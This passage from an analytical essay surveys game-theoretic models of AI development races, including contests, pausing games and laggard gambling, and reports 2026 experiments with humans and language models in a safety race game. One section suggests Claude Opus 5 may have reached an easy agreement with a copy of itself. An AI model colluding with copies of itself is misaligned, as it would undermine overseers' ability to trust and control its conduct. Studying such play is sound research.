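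The weighted average also lets a careful team partly make up for a reckless one, which is questionable. Suppose instead that a disaster happens if either team's AI fails. The chance of avoiding one is then the product of the two safety levels. With no information and an enmity of 1, this doesn't change the teams' behaviour. The rival's safety level is the same whatever its capability, so it multiplies a team's expected payoff by the same amount whatever safety level that team chooses. At μ = 1, two teams still choose a safety level of 0.5, but both AIs are safe only a quarter of the time, so the disaster risk rises from 50% to 75%.

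With private information, the teams do become more reckless. A rival just ahead of a team is safer than the weaker rivals the team already beats, so overtaking it is worth more than an average win. Without luck, a team with capability x lowers its safety level from x/2 to x/3.

### When every team pays for its own skimping

Suppose we change the model so that a team that lowers its safety level to 1 − x loses x whether it wins or not. For example, x could be the chance of an accident in the team's own laboratory that does the team as much harm as winning would do it good. Before subtracting this loss, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Economists call this kind of loss a sunk cost, and it turns the race into an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the item. The original race at an enmity of 1 was like an auction in which only the winner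 pays.

Suppose both teams know that one of them has a lead of a < 1, and that luck plays no part. No pair of fixed choices is stable. A rival that is going to lose would rather not skimp on safety at all. The leader can then stop skimping too, but this lets the rival win by skimping slightly more than a. Each team therefore has to make its level of skimping unpredictable.

The rival will never skimp by more than 1, because even winning would then leave it with a negative payoff. The leader can therefore guarantee a win by skimping by 1 − a, which leaves it with a payoff of a. In equilibrium, the leader's average payoff is exactly a, and the rival's is zero.

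A team will only randomise between options that are equally good for it. If the leader skimps by x, it wins when the rival skimps by less than x + a, so

(chance that the rival skimps by less than x + a) − x = a

The chance that the rival skimps by less than any amount y between a and 1 is therefore y. The same reasoning for the rival shows that the chance of the leader skimping by less than y − a is also y. This gives the following strategies:

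- The leader takes full precautions with probability a. Otherwise it skimps by an amount between 0 and 1 − a, with every amount equally likely.
- The rival takes full precautions with probability a. Otherwise it skimps by an amount between a and 1, with every amount equally likely.

On average the leader skimps by (1 − a)²/2 and the rival by (1 − a²)/2. These add up to 1 − a.

| Lead (a) | Leader's average skimping | Rival's average skimping | Total | Leader's chance of winning |
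|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 91% |

In the original race with public information and an enmity of 1, the leader alone skimps by 1 − a. The totals are equal because in both races the leader's payoff equals its lead, the rival gets nothing, and the competition destroys the rest of the prize.

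When capabilities are uniform between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/3. For μ up to 1, the average total is therefore 1 − μ/3, which is 0.67 at μ = 1. For wider ranges, some leads exceed 1 and nobody skimps in those races, so the average total falls to 0.42 at μ = 2 and 0.23 at μ = 4. Widening the capability range reduces skimping in this race just as much as it did in the original one.

The danger is divided differently between A and B, though. In the original race, B always loses, so it might as well drop every precaution. Here B takes full precautions 30% of the time, but it also wins 45% of the time. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, the risk is 51%, compared with 70% in the original race at the same enmity.

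### Decisiveness and discouragement

These results assume that the higher score always wins. Che and Gale (2000) relaxed this assumption in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, studying contests that depend on the difference between the competitors' efforts and range from a lottery to an all-pay auction. As the outcome becomes more sensitive to effort, the equilibrium approaches that of the all-pay auction, whose main features hold over a wide range of sensitivities.

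Che and Gale assumed that every amount of luck within fixed limits was equally likely. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) solved the contest for smoother distributions of luck, including the logistic distribution in the race model. The competitors' average payoffs again approach those of the all-pay auction as luck disappears. With enough luck, neither side makes any effort, which Ewerhart calls peace. For two equal teams with a prize of 1, this happens when m is 4 or less. Without luck, the same teams skimp by a total of 1, so greater decisiveness is dangerous for them.

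For unequal teams, greater decisiveness can have the opposite effect. A weaker competitor that expects to lose may stop trying, and the stronger one can then try less hard too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. It occurs only if competitors who try and lose end up worse off than if they hadn't tried. In the race, effort means skimping on safety, so a discouraged team takes fewer risks.

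To see this in the race model, suppose that skimping by x costs a team 2x², win or lose, so each further cut hurts more than the last. (With this cost and the values of m below, neither team needs to randomise.) If the leader wins with probability P, a small cut in safety, d, raises either team's chance of winning by d·m·P(1 − P) and costs it 4x·d. Setting these equal gives

x = m·P(1 − P)/4

Both teams skimp on safety by the same amount, so the leader keeps its whole lead. The last column is an average over capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, where both teams know the lead in each draw.

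| Decisiveness (m) | Skimping by equal teams | Skimping with a lead of 0.5 | Average skimping at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Equal teams skimp more on safety as the race becomes more decisive. When one team leads by 0.5, skimping peaks near m = 3, where the leader wins 82% of the time. Beyond that point, a further cut in safety is unlikely to change the winner, so both teams become more careful. The peak always comes when the leader's odds of winning are about 4.7 to 1, so with a smaller lead it comes in a more decisive race.

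The last column shows that this doesn't make decisive races safer overall. Higher decisiveness makes lopsided races safer but close races much more dangerous, and when capabilities are uniformly distributed, the added danger outweighs the added safety. Widening the capability range still reduces average skimping, from 0.19 to 0.11 when μ rises from 1 to 2 at m = 6.

With the ratio form, total effort peaks at the same odds. In the doctoral thesis *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, Wang (2010) treats the exponent r as the accuracy with which a contest picks the competitor who tried harder. The two competitors differ in their cost per unit of effort, and neither has a head start. If the weaker competitor's cost is six times the stronger's, total effort peaks at r = 0.86, where the stronger competitor's odds of winning are about 4.7 to 1. Without luck, total effort is a third lower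 than at the peak.

In Wang's account, the weaker competitor first tries harder and then tries less. The thesis gives the example of table tennis, whose international federation shortened games from 21 points to 11 in 2000. Wang suggests that one reason was to give other teams more hope against China. The federation wanted more effort, so it had reason to increase the role of luck. Someone who wants less skimping on safety in a lopsided race would want to reduce it.

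Wang concludes that effort peaks in this way only if the costs differ by a factor of more than about 3.6, and that when they are closer, effort rises and then stays constant. But the thesis's own formulas show a fall in that case too. If the stronger side's cost is 1 per unit and the weaker side's is twice that, total effort drops from 0.42 of the prize at r = 1.38 to 0.375 at r = 2. Wang did not rule out other equilibria at high accuracy.

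*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (2022) finds a similar pattern when the players value the prize differently. Total effort is highest at some r below 2, and the more the players differ, the lower that r is. The same is true of the winner's expected effort, the relevant measure if only the winner's AI is dangerous.

So a more decisive race can be safer when skimping hurts a team whether or not it wins, the teams know that they are unequal, and the leader is already very likely to win. The trailing team is discouraged because skimping would hurt it even if it lost. In the earlier race with luck, where skimping hurt a team only if it won, the trailing team became more reckless as m rose.

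Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical basis in single-step contests. Among the commonly used models, they find only one, in two equivalent versions, in which inequality makes both competitors try less, as the usual account holds. The calculation above uses that model. In one of their counterexamples, an advantage makes the stronger player's effort more effective and the weaker player's less effective, and total effort rises as the players become less equal.

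The outcome can also depend on the contest rule. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that in standard lottery contests, a leader's effort makes the other player's effort less effective at the margin. They build a contest in which it can make that effort more effective. In an AI race, a leader that demonstrates a new method might make its rivals' work more productive, so they would have less reason to give up.

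Drugov and Ryvkin cite mixed evidence from sport. Studies found that a star's presence made other competitors perform worse in golf and chess, but better in sprinting and swimming.

### A race that weaker teams do not enter

Discouragement can also keep a team out of the race altogether. Naudé and Dimitri (2020), whose work Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, model a race for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match humans at any kind of problem. Each team decides how much to invest in research and pays for it whether it wins or loses. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team succeeds with probability

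p·x/(b + x + y)

where p is the highest chance of success its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. With a prize of 1 and a cost of k per unit of investment, a team's competitiveness is p/k − b.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams maximise their chance of winning as long as they don't expect to lose money, so only the most competitive team invests. For example, let b be 0.4 and k be 0.5 for both teams, and let p be 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other, which makes their competitiveness 1.2 and 0.8. The first team invests 1.2, has a 60% chance of success and expects to just break even. The second would expect to lose money at any level of investment, so it doesn't invest.

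This result depends heavily on the stronger team being willing to spend all its expected profit on winning. If that team maximised profit instead, it would invest only 0.3 in this example, and the weaker team would then enter and invest 0.5.

Naudé and Dimitri infer that few teams will compete for general AI, which should make the race easier to control. They recommend taxing a winner more heavily the less friendly its AI is, and having governments buy AI that meets certain safety conditions. A high enough tax would stop teams from investing. They also suggest rewarding partial successes, which in their model makes teams invest more. They say such rewards also make general AI more likely and public control more urgent.

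However, teams in their model choose only how much to invest, not what precautions to take, and their investment does not affect how dangerous their AI will be. A tax that depends on friendliness would presumably encourage precautions in practice, but in this model the government assigns a friendliness number to the finished AI, and a team can reduce its expected tax only by investing less. The idea that fewer competitors means a safer AI comes from Armstrong and colleagues, whose model lets teams choose their precautions but not stay out of the race.

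## Races over time and the choice to pause

So far each team has made one choice, how many precautions to take, and that choice has settled the race. Real developers work for years and can speed up, slow down or stop. Four recent models give competitors some of these options. We can use them to check whether a race is still safer when taking risks gains a competitor little ground. We can also check whether a race is still usually more dangerous when luck matters less, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found for a single choice of safety level.

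### Choosing how fast to go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N identical labs chooses a constant share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer running dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

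The labs compete for a prize, which is commercial leadership. If labs A and B finish after T_A and T_B months, the odds of A winning rather than B are

e^(κ(T_B − T_A))

This is the logistic rule from earlier sections, with finishing dates in place of scores. The parameter κ measures how decisive each month of head start is. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5.

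To find how fast the labs go, suppose one of them finishes a month sooner. Let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which the total hazard would fall if every lab took a month longer. Each lab runs one of the N projects that create the hazard, so finishing a month sooner adds V/N to the total and lowers that lab's expected payoff by the same fraction.

The lab also gains in two ways. It collects its payoff a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. It is also more likely to win the prize. When the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance, and a month's head start adds κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N) to it. If the prize is a share π of everything the labs stand to gain, this raises the lab's expected payoff by the fraction κπ(N − 1)/N. The labs speed up until the loss equals the gain:

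V/N = r + κπ(N − 1)/N, which gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the least hazard that another month of delay must remove for racing labs to accept it. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the total, this threshold is 8.3% a month. If a rule set the same speed for every lab, the threshold would be r, or 0.25%, because whoever set the rule would weigh all of the hazard and no lab could get ahead of another.

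The table shows what three racing labs do at different values of κ.

| Decisiveness (κ per month) | Compute for research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| 0.0375 (half) | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| 0.075 (fitted) | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 0.15 (double) | 95% | 15 | 81% |

At double the fitted value, the labs use all the compute left over from safety research. Under the common rule, they would use 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face a 6% risk.

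Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research and chose κ to produce that result. The 75% risk at the resulting research speed is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Even the direction depends on V rising with the speed of research, which it does in Gan's main case but not in every variation.

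The effect of decisiveness also depends on how much of the hazard each lab counts. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, with the contest still at full strength, the labs would use 3.1% of their compute for research and the risk would be 33%. Each lab normally counts only a third of that hazard, which triples the weight it gives to every private benefit of speed, including the prize, relative to the hazard.

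The assumption that safety effort is fixed also matters. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for every lab, the labs respond by putting the other 75% into research, and the risk is still 54%. Because the model sets the safety share, the labs take risks by choosing to move fast, not by choosing to skimp on safety research.

Labs would do less research if it saved fewer months but added as much hazard, which parallels the original finding about capability and risk-taking. A lab's gain from extra research is proportional to the months it saves. Halving research from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to 22, because compute doubles every six months and a slower lab does its later work with more of it.

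The table covers only identical labs, but repeating the calculation for labs with unequal chances shows that a lead gives every lab slightly less reason to hurry. When three labs are level, the prize makes saving a month worth 2.5% of a lab's expected payoff. If one lab is a year ahead of two level rivals, its chance of winning is 55%, and saving a month is worth 2.1% of its expected payoff and 2.3% of each rival's.

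A lab that holds back on its own achieves little. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

### Pausing or racing

Roussel and colleagues give each of two states a simpler choice between racing, with a safety level of 0.85, and pausing, with a safety level of 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C in a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, corresponds to enmity in the original model. When C is above 0, a catastrophe is worse than a rival's victory even if W is 1, which the original payoffs do not allow.

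When both states pause, one of them still wins, so a pause in this model is closer to a race with full precautions than to a halt. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula it is the role of luck in determining who wins, the inverse of decisiveness.

Suppose the rival pauses. If the leading state races, it raises its chance of winning, but a win now carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It prefers to pause if

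C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

where s is the safety level of a state that races and P is the leader's chance of losing when both pause. A leader with a small P has little to gain from racing, so it pauses even if it does not consider a catastrophe much worse than losing.

When the states are level and W is 1, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% at σ = 0.1, and the state pauses only if C is at least 1.6. At σ = 0.2, racing raises the chance only to 68%, and a C of about 0.8 is enough to make the state pause. Cutting W to 0.7 while leaving σ at 0.1 has almost the same effect as doubling σ.

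A state needs a stronger reason to pause if its rival is racing. For evenly matched states, C must then be at least 8.9 at σ = 0.1 and 2.2 at σ = 0.2. Between this threshold and the lower one that applies when the rival pauses, each state does what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because a shared pause and a race are both stable.

A lead changes the two states' incentives in opposite directions. Suppose one state leads by 0.3, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1. The leader pauses whatever its rival does and however small C is. When the leader pauses, the trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing, and it does so unless C is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

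The laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a state level with its rival because, as in the earlier races, its recklessness matters only if it wins. Racing can make its small chance of winning several times larger.

A lead can stop two states from both pausing. If C is 2, evenly matched states can both pause, with no risk of catastrophe. If one leads by 0.3, the other races, and the risk rises to 2.7%. That is still far below the 15% risk if they were evenly matched and both raced.

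Roussel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. This is true when the states are level, but not always when one is ahead. In this table, the lead is fixed at 0.3, with W set to 1 and C to 0, which gives the payoffs of the original model at an enmity of 1.

| Luck (σ) | Leader | Laggard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pauses | Cannot win | 0% |
| 0.1 | Pauses | Races | 2.7% |
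| 0.2 | Races | Races | 15% |
| 0.5 | Pauses | Races | 6.4% |
| 1 | Pauses | Pauses | 0% |

At σ = 0.2, the leader races because it would have an 82% chance of winning if both teams raced, but only a 68% chance if it paused while the laggard raced. When luck matters more, racing improves the leader's chance too little to be worth the danger. As the role of luck grows, the risk therefore rises and then falls, as it did when teams could choose any safety level and knew that one of them was ahead.

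We can also use this model to separate luck from the return to risk-taking. Suppose racing is as dangerous as before but gains a state only half as much ground. If the states are level, this has exactly the same effect as doubling σ. But if one state is ahead, doubling σ from 0.1 in the table raises the risk from 2.7% to 15%, while halving the ground gained lowers it to 1.4%.

These results come from a game in which each state chooses once. A laggard cannot reconsider after seeing the leader pause, and neither state can continue more slowly while taking more precautions.

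### When a laggard gambles

In the original model with public information, the runner-up never wins and a longer lead always makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* how this can fail if states choose when to deploy a technology they are still learning to control.

The two states each have a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology to gain a decisive advantage. A state at level 2 can deploy its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only a version it barely understands. An attempt may succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both states. If the race continues, each state has some chance of moving up a level, and at level 3 the technology is completely safe.

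The values in this example are close to a set that Stafford and colleagues use. The leader, at level 2, can deploy a version with a 13% chance of winning in each period and a 1% chance of disaster. The laggard, at level 1, has a version with a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. Each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more.

If both states are at level 2, both deploy the safer version, and the overall risk of disaster is about 7%. If one state is behind and enmity is 0.6, that state waits, and the risk is again about 7%. If enmity is 0.9, it deploys, and the risk is 41%.

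The laggard gambles because it will probably lose if it waits. At an enmity of 0.9, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, so a small chance of winning is worth a much larger chance of disaster. If the laggard caught up, a far safer version would give it a better chance of winning, and it would stop gambling. People who fell behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tended to gamble.

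The laggard also has to be capable enough for the gamble to be worth taking. Stafford and colleagues multiply enmity by the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology settles the race, by a win or a disaster. Under certain conditions on the other values, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when this product is high and less dangerous when it is moderate. When the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who cuts a corner only when far enough behind to need the shortcut and close enough for it to work.

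Two features of the model reverse the original result. The laggard can still win, because an attempt may succeed whoever is ahead. Its attempt can also cause a disaster without winning the race. The second feature is less important than it seems, since Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when an accident harms only the state that causes it. When the danger is shared, a leader may also deploy early to end the race before its rival can cause a disaster.

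Safety research can backfire here too. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Reducing that risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely. Large enough reductions would still help, because states that already deploy their most powerful version every time cannot become more reckless.

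Stafford and colleagues would rather countries reduce enmity than help a laggard catch up. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the risk. But a laggard too weak to gamble becomes dangerous as it improves, so help that stops halfway could do harm.

### Slowing down near a safety threshold

A deployed technology cannot be taken back in that model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any moment. Safety research sets a capability threshold that rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

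Two patterns of behaviour can be equilibria. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it does. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting.

Which pattern is possible depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Suppose a year of a firm's own full-speed work raises its profit by about 40%, a year of its rival's work lowers it by about 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. (These are continuous growth rates, and the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold.)

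- If the hazard is below 10% a year, the firms race. Racing together makes their profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, which more than pays for the danger.
- If it is between 10% and 20%, both patterns are equilibria.
- If it is above 20%, only pacing is. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth, and avoiding the danger is worth more than that.

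When one firm is ahead, the follower works at full speed, and the leader chooses between racing and waiting for the follower to catch up. With a hazard of 15%, a discount rate of 25% a year and a leader exactly at the threshold, racing forever is worth five times the leader's current annual profit. Waiting is worth 6.7 times that profit if the lead is tiny, but this falls towards 4 as the lead grows. The leader therefore waits if its lead is shorter than about two years of full-speed work, and races if it is longer.

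A longer lead can make a leader less careful, the reverse of what happens in the original model. The leader can share the benefits of pacing only once its rival has caught up, and a leader with a long lead has to give up its advantage over many years before that happens. If the hazard is above 20%, the leader waits no matter how long its lead is.

The leader also has to believe that the follower will slow down after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both patterns are equilibria and the follower always races. If the leader slows down until the follower catches up, it earns about 1.5% less than if it races from the start, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

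Secrecy is harmful here because restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other does. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, tied firms can keep pacing if progress stays hidden for no more than about four years when the hazard is 15%, or about eight months when it is 11%. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, but the teams in their model cannot respond to what they see.

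Luck does not affect who leads in this model. *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, does vary decisiveness. In it, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. In one example, the firms divide a market by the logistic rule, with decisiveness γ. The paper derives limits on how long the more advanced firm develops before it stops. For one of the paper's sets of values, these limits are as follows:

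| Decisiveness (γ) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 6.6 |

The upper limit comes from firms that are equally advanced. Any progress wins them customers, so they go further into danger when the market is more decisive. The lower limit comes from a firm whose rival never started. In a very decisive market, that firm already has nearly every customer, so it has little reason to continue.

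### Leads and luck compared

| Model | What a lead does | What more luck does |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Gives every lab slightly less reason to hurry | Slows the labs down |
| Roussel and colleagues | Makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard readier to race | Makes level states readier to pause, but can push a leader into racing |
| Stafford and colleagues | Raises the risk if the laggard is hostile and capable | Not varied separately, but the laggard gambles only because it can win from behind |
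| Fudenberg and Koh | Lets the leader wait for its rival, though a long lead may make waiting too costly | No luck in who leads |

The models differ on the effect of leads mainly because they make different assumptions about what the laggard has to lose. Gan's laggard keeps a valuable business even if it loses the prize, and a catastrophe at any lab would destroy that business, so falling behind does not make it desperate. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the hostile laggard has almost nothing left to protect. An AI developer in second place with a healthy business is closer to Gan's laggard, while a state that expects a rival's victory to end its independence is closer to the hostile one.

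The findings on luck are more consistent, but only for evenly matched competitors. In both models that vary the role of luck, these competitors are more careful when luck matters more. When one side is known to be ahead, luck also gives the other side a chance, which can tempt the side that is behind to gamble and frighten the leader into racing.

The return to risk-taking has a more consistent effect. Labs slow down if extra research saves them less time, and a leader and a laggard face less danger if racing gains less ground. A laggard does not gamble with technology that is too weak to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, firms would lose less by staying at the threshold. Pacing would then be possible at a hazard of 5% a year instead of 10%, and racing would stop being an equilibrium once the hazard exceeded 10% a year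 instead of 20%.

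## What experiments and AI developers' conduct show

The race models' predictions about leads and luck differ, so it matters which model resembles real competition. Two experiments from 2026 used the same small AI race, one with people and one with language models. Neither varied the players' capability or the importance of luck, so they show more about how players respond to danger and to each other than about which race model is right.

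### People in a race game

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked them to play rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more that round. Against a Safe rival, it paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1; against an Unsafe rival, it paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

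The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser never suffered a setback, however many Unsafe choices it had made. In this respect the game resembles the original race at an enmity of 1, where skimping on safety hurts a team only if it wins.

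The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
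| Safe once, otherwise Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Two cautious players split the prize, but either could win all of it at little risk by playing Unsafe for a single round. The same temptation led teams A and B to undercut each other. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival is always Unsafe would do best to lose on purpose, since 17 units for certain is better than a 10% chance of 68.

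Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how they played. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, although always playing Unsafe against a Safe rival was worth four times as much at 60% as at 90%.

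The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One figure caption reverses the difference, but the averages and test statistics show that Unsafe play was more common at 10%.) It is hard to know how much of this was a response to the lower risk, because the group played after the other two and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

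### Rivals and leads in the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their main predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In the fullest regression, if a player had just chosen Safe and the race was roughly level, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607).

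Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because if both players in a pair like risk, Unsafe choices will follow each other even if neither player is reacting to the other. When a second regression gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe, the coefficient falls to 0.28, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and its p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

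The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction (+0.17). A simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases showed no clear relationship between being ahead and choosing Unsafe.

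The results also don't establish how being ahead affects people's choices. Everyone started level, so the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. The leaders were therefore disproportionately people who already favoured Unsafe, which could hide a real tendency for people to become more careful once ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one choice on the next.

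In the original model's terms, μ was zero in every group, because the players had no differences in capability. Decisiveness was infinite, because the player with more steps always won. Only the danger of Unsafe development varied. The original model predicts that two teams who know they are equal, with an enmity of 1, will drop every precaution. These participants chose Safe more than 40% of the time. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, although the stakes were small and many participants may have just been trying things out.

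A few changes to the game would test the model much more directly. Randomly giving one player a head start would separate the effect of a lead from the habits of people who earn one. If the leader stayed Safe, the other player would need four Unsafe rounds to erase a two-step head start. Reducing an Unsafe move from 1.5 steps to 1.1 would test whether people skimp less on safety when they gain less by it. Adding a random number to each player's total would test the effect of luck. To increase the role of luck, the experimenters should stretch a single distribution, since Drugov and Ryvkin showed that a larger variance alone need not reduce effort.

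### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game. Each model played against a copy of itself at all three levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human average, and Google's three Gemini models did so between 73% and 83% of the time.

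Several models responded to the danger much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe to almost never choosing it. That switch would also earn a pair the most under the payoff table. Two players who always choose Unsafe get 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, slightly more than the 59 they would get by staying Safe, but only 7 at 90%. Such an agreement is easy to reach with a copy of oneself, so Opus 5 might play quite differently against another model. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk, choosing Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time.

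The models' play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of 760 players, human and artificial, into eleven common patterns, leaving out about an eighth that fitted none. People used all eleven patterns, while Claude Opus 5 used two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

Populations with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice and measured how much its predictions relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was close to theirs. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, similar to that for people, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

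The Unsafe rate rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. The human participants' own appetite for risk barely correlated with how they played.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These results are weak evidence on whether more teams make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

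A model's choices reveal little about its strategy if it has lost track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested in detail whether a model could follow the game only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, fairly old model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17%. Its choices also changed when the experimenters replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The newer models may well understand the game far better, but this study doesn't show that they do.

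These results would matter most if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do. They provide little evidence about how the companies' managers decide now.

### Tournaments with leads and luck

Older experiments come closer to testing leads and luck, although they did not involve AI. In *Tournaments and piece rates*, Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) tested Lazear and Rosen's theory in a laboratory. Each participant paid for a level of effort, the experimenters added a random number, and the higher total won the larger prize. Average effort was close to the theory's prediction, but individual effort varied widely. Participants with higher costs than their opponents chose more effort than the theory predicted, which counts against the idea that a disadvantage reliably discourages people.

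Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, directly studied how a lead affects risk-taking. Two players each choose between a safe option and a risky one, and one of them may start ahead. The best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' risks tend to succeed or fail together.

To see why, suppose one player leads by 1, and the risky option adds a random amount to a player's score, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

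| Who takes the risk | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 100% |
| Only the trailing player | 84% |
| Both, with separate luck | 76% |
| Both, with the same luck | 100% |

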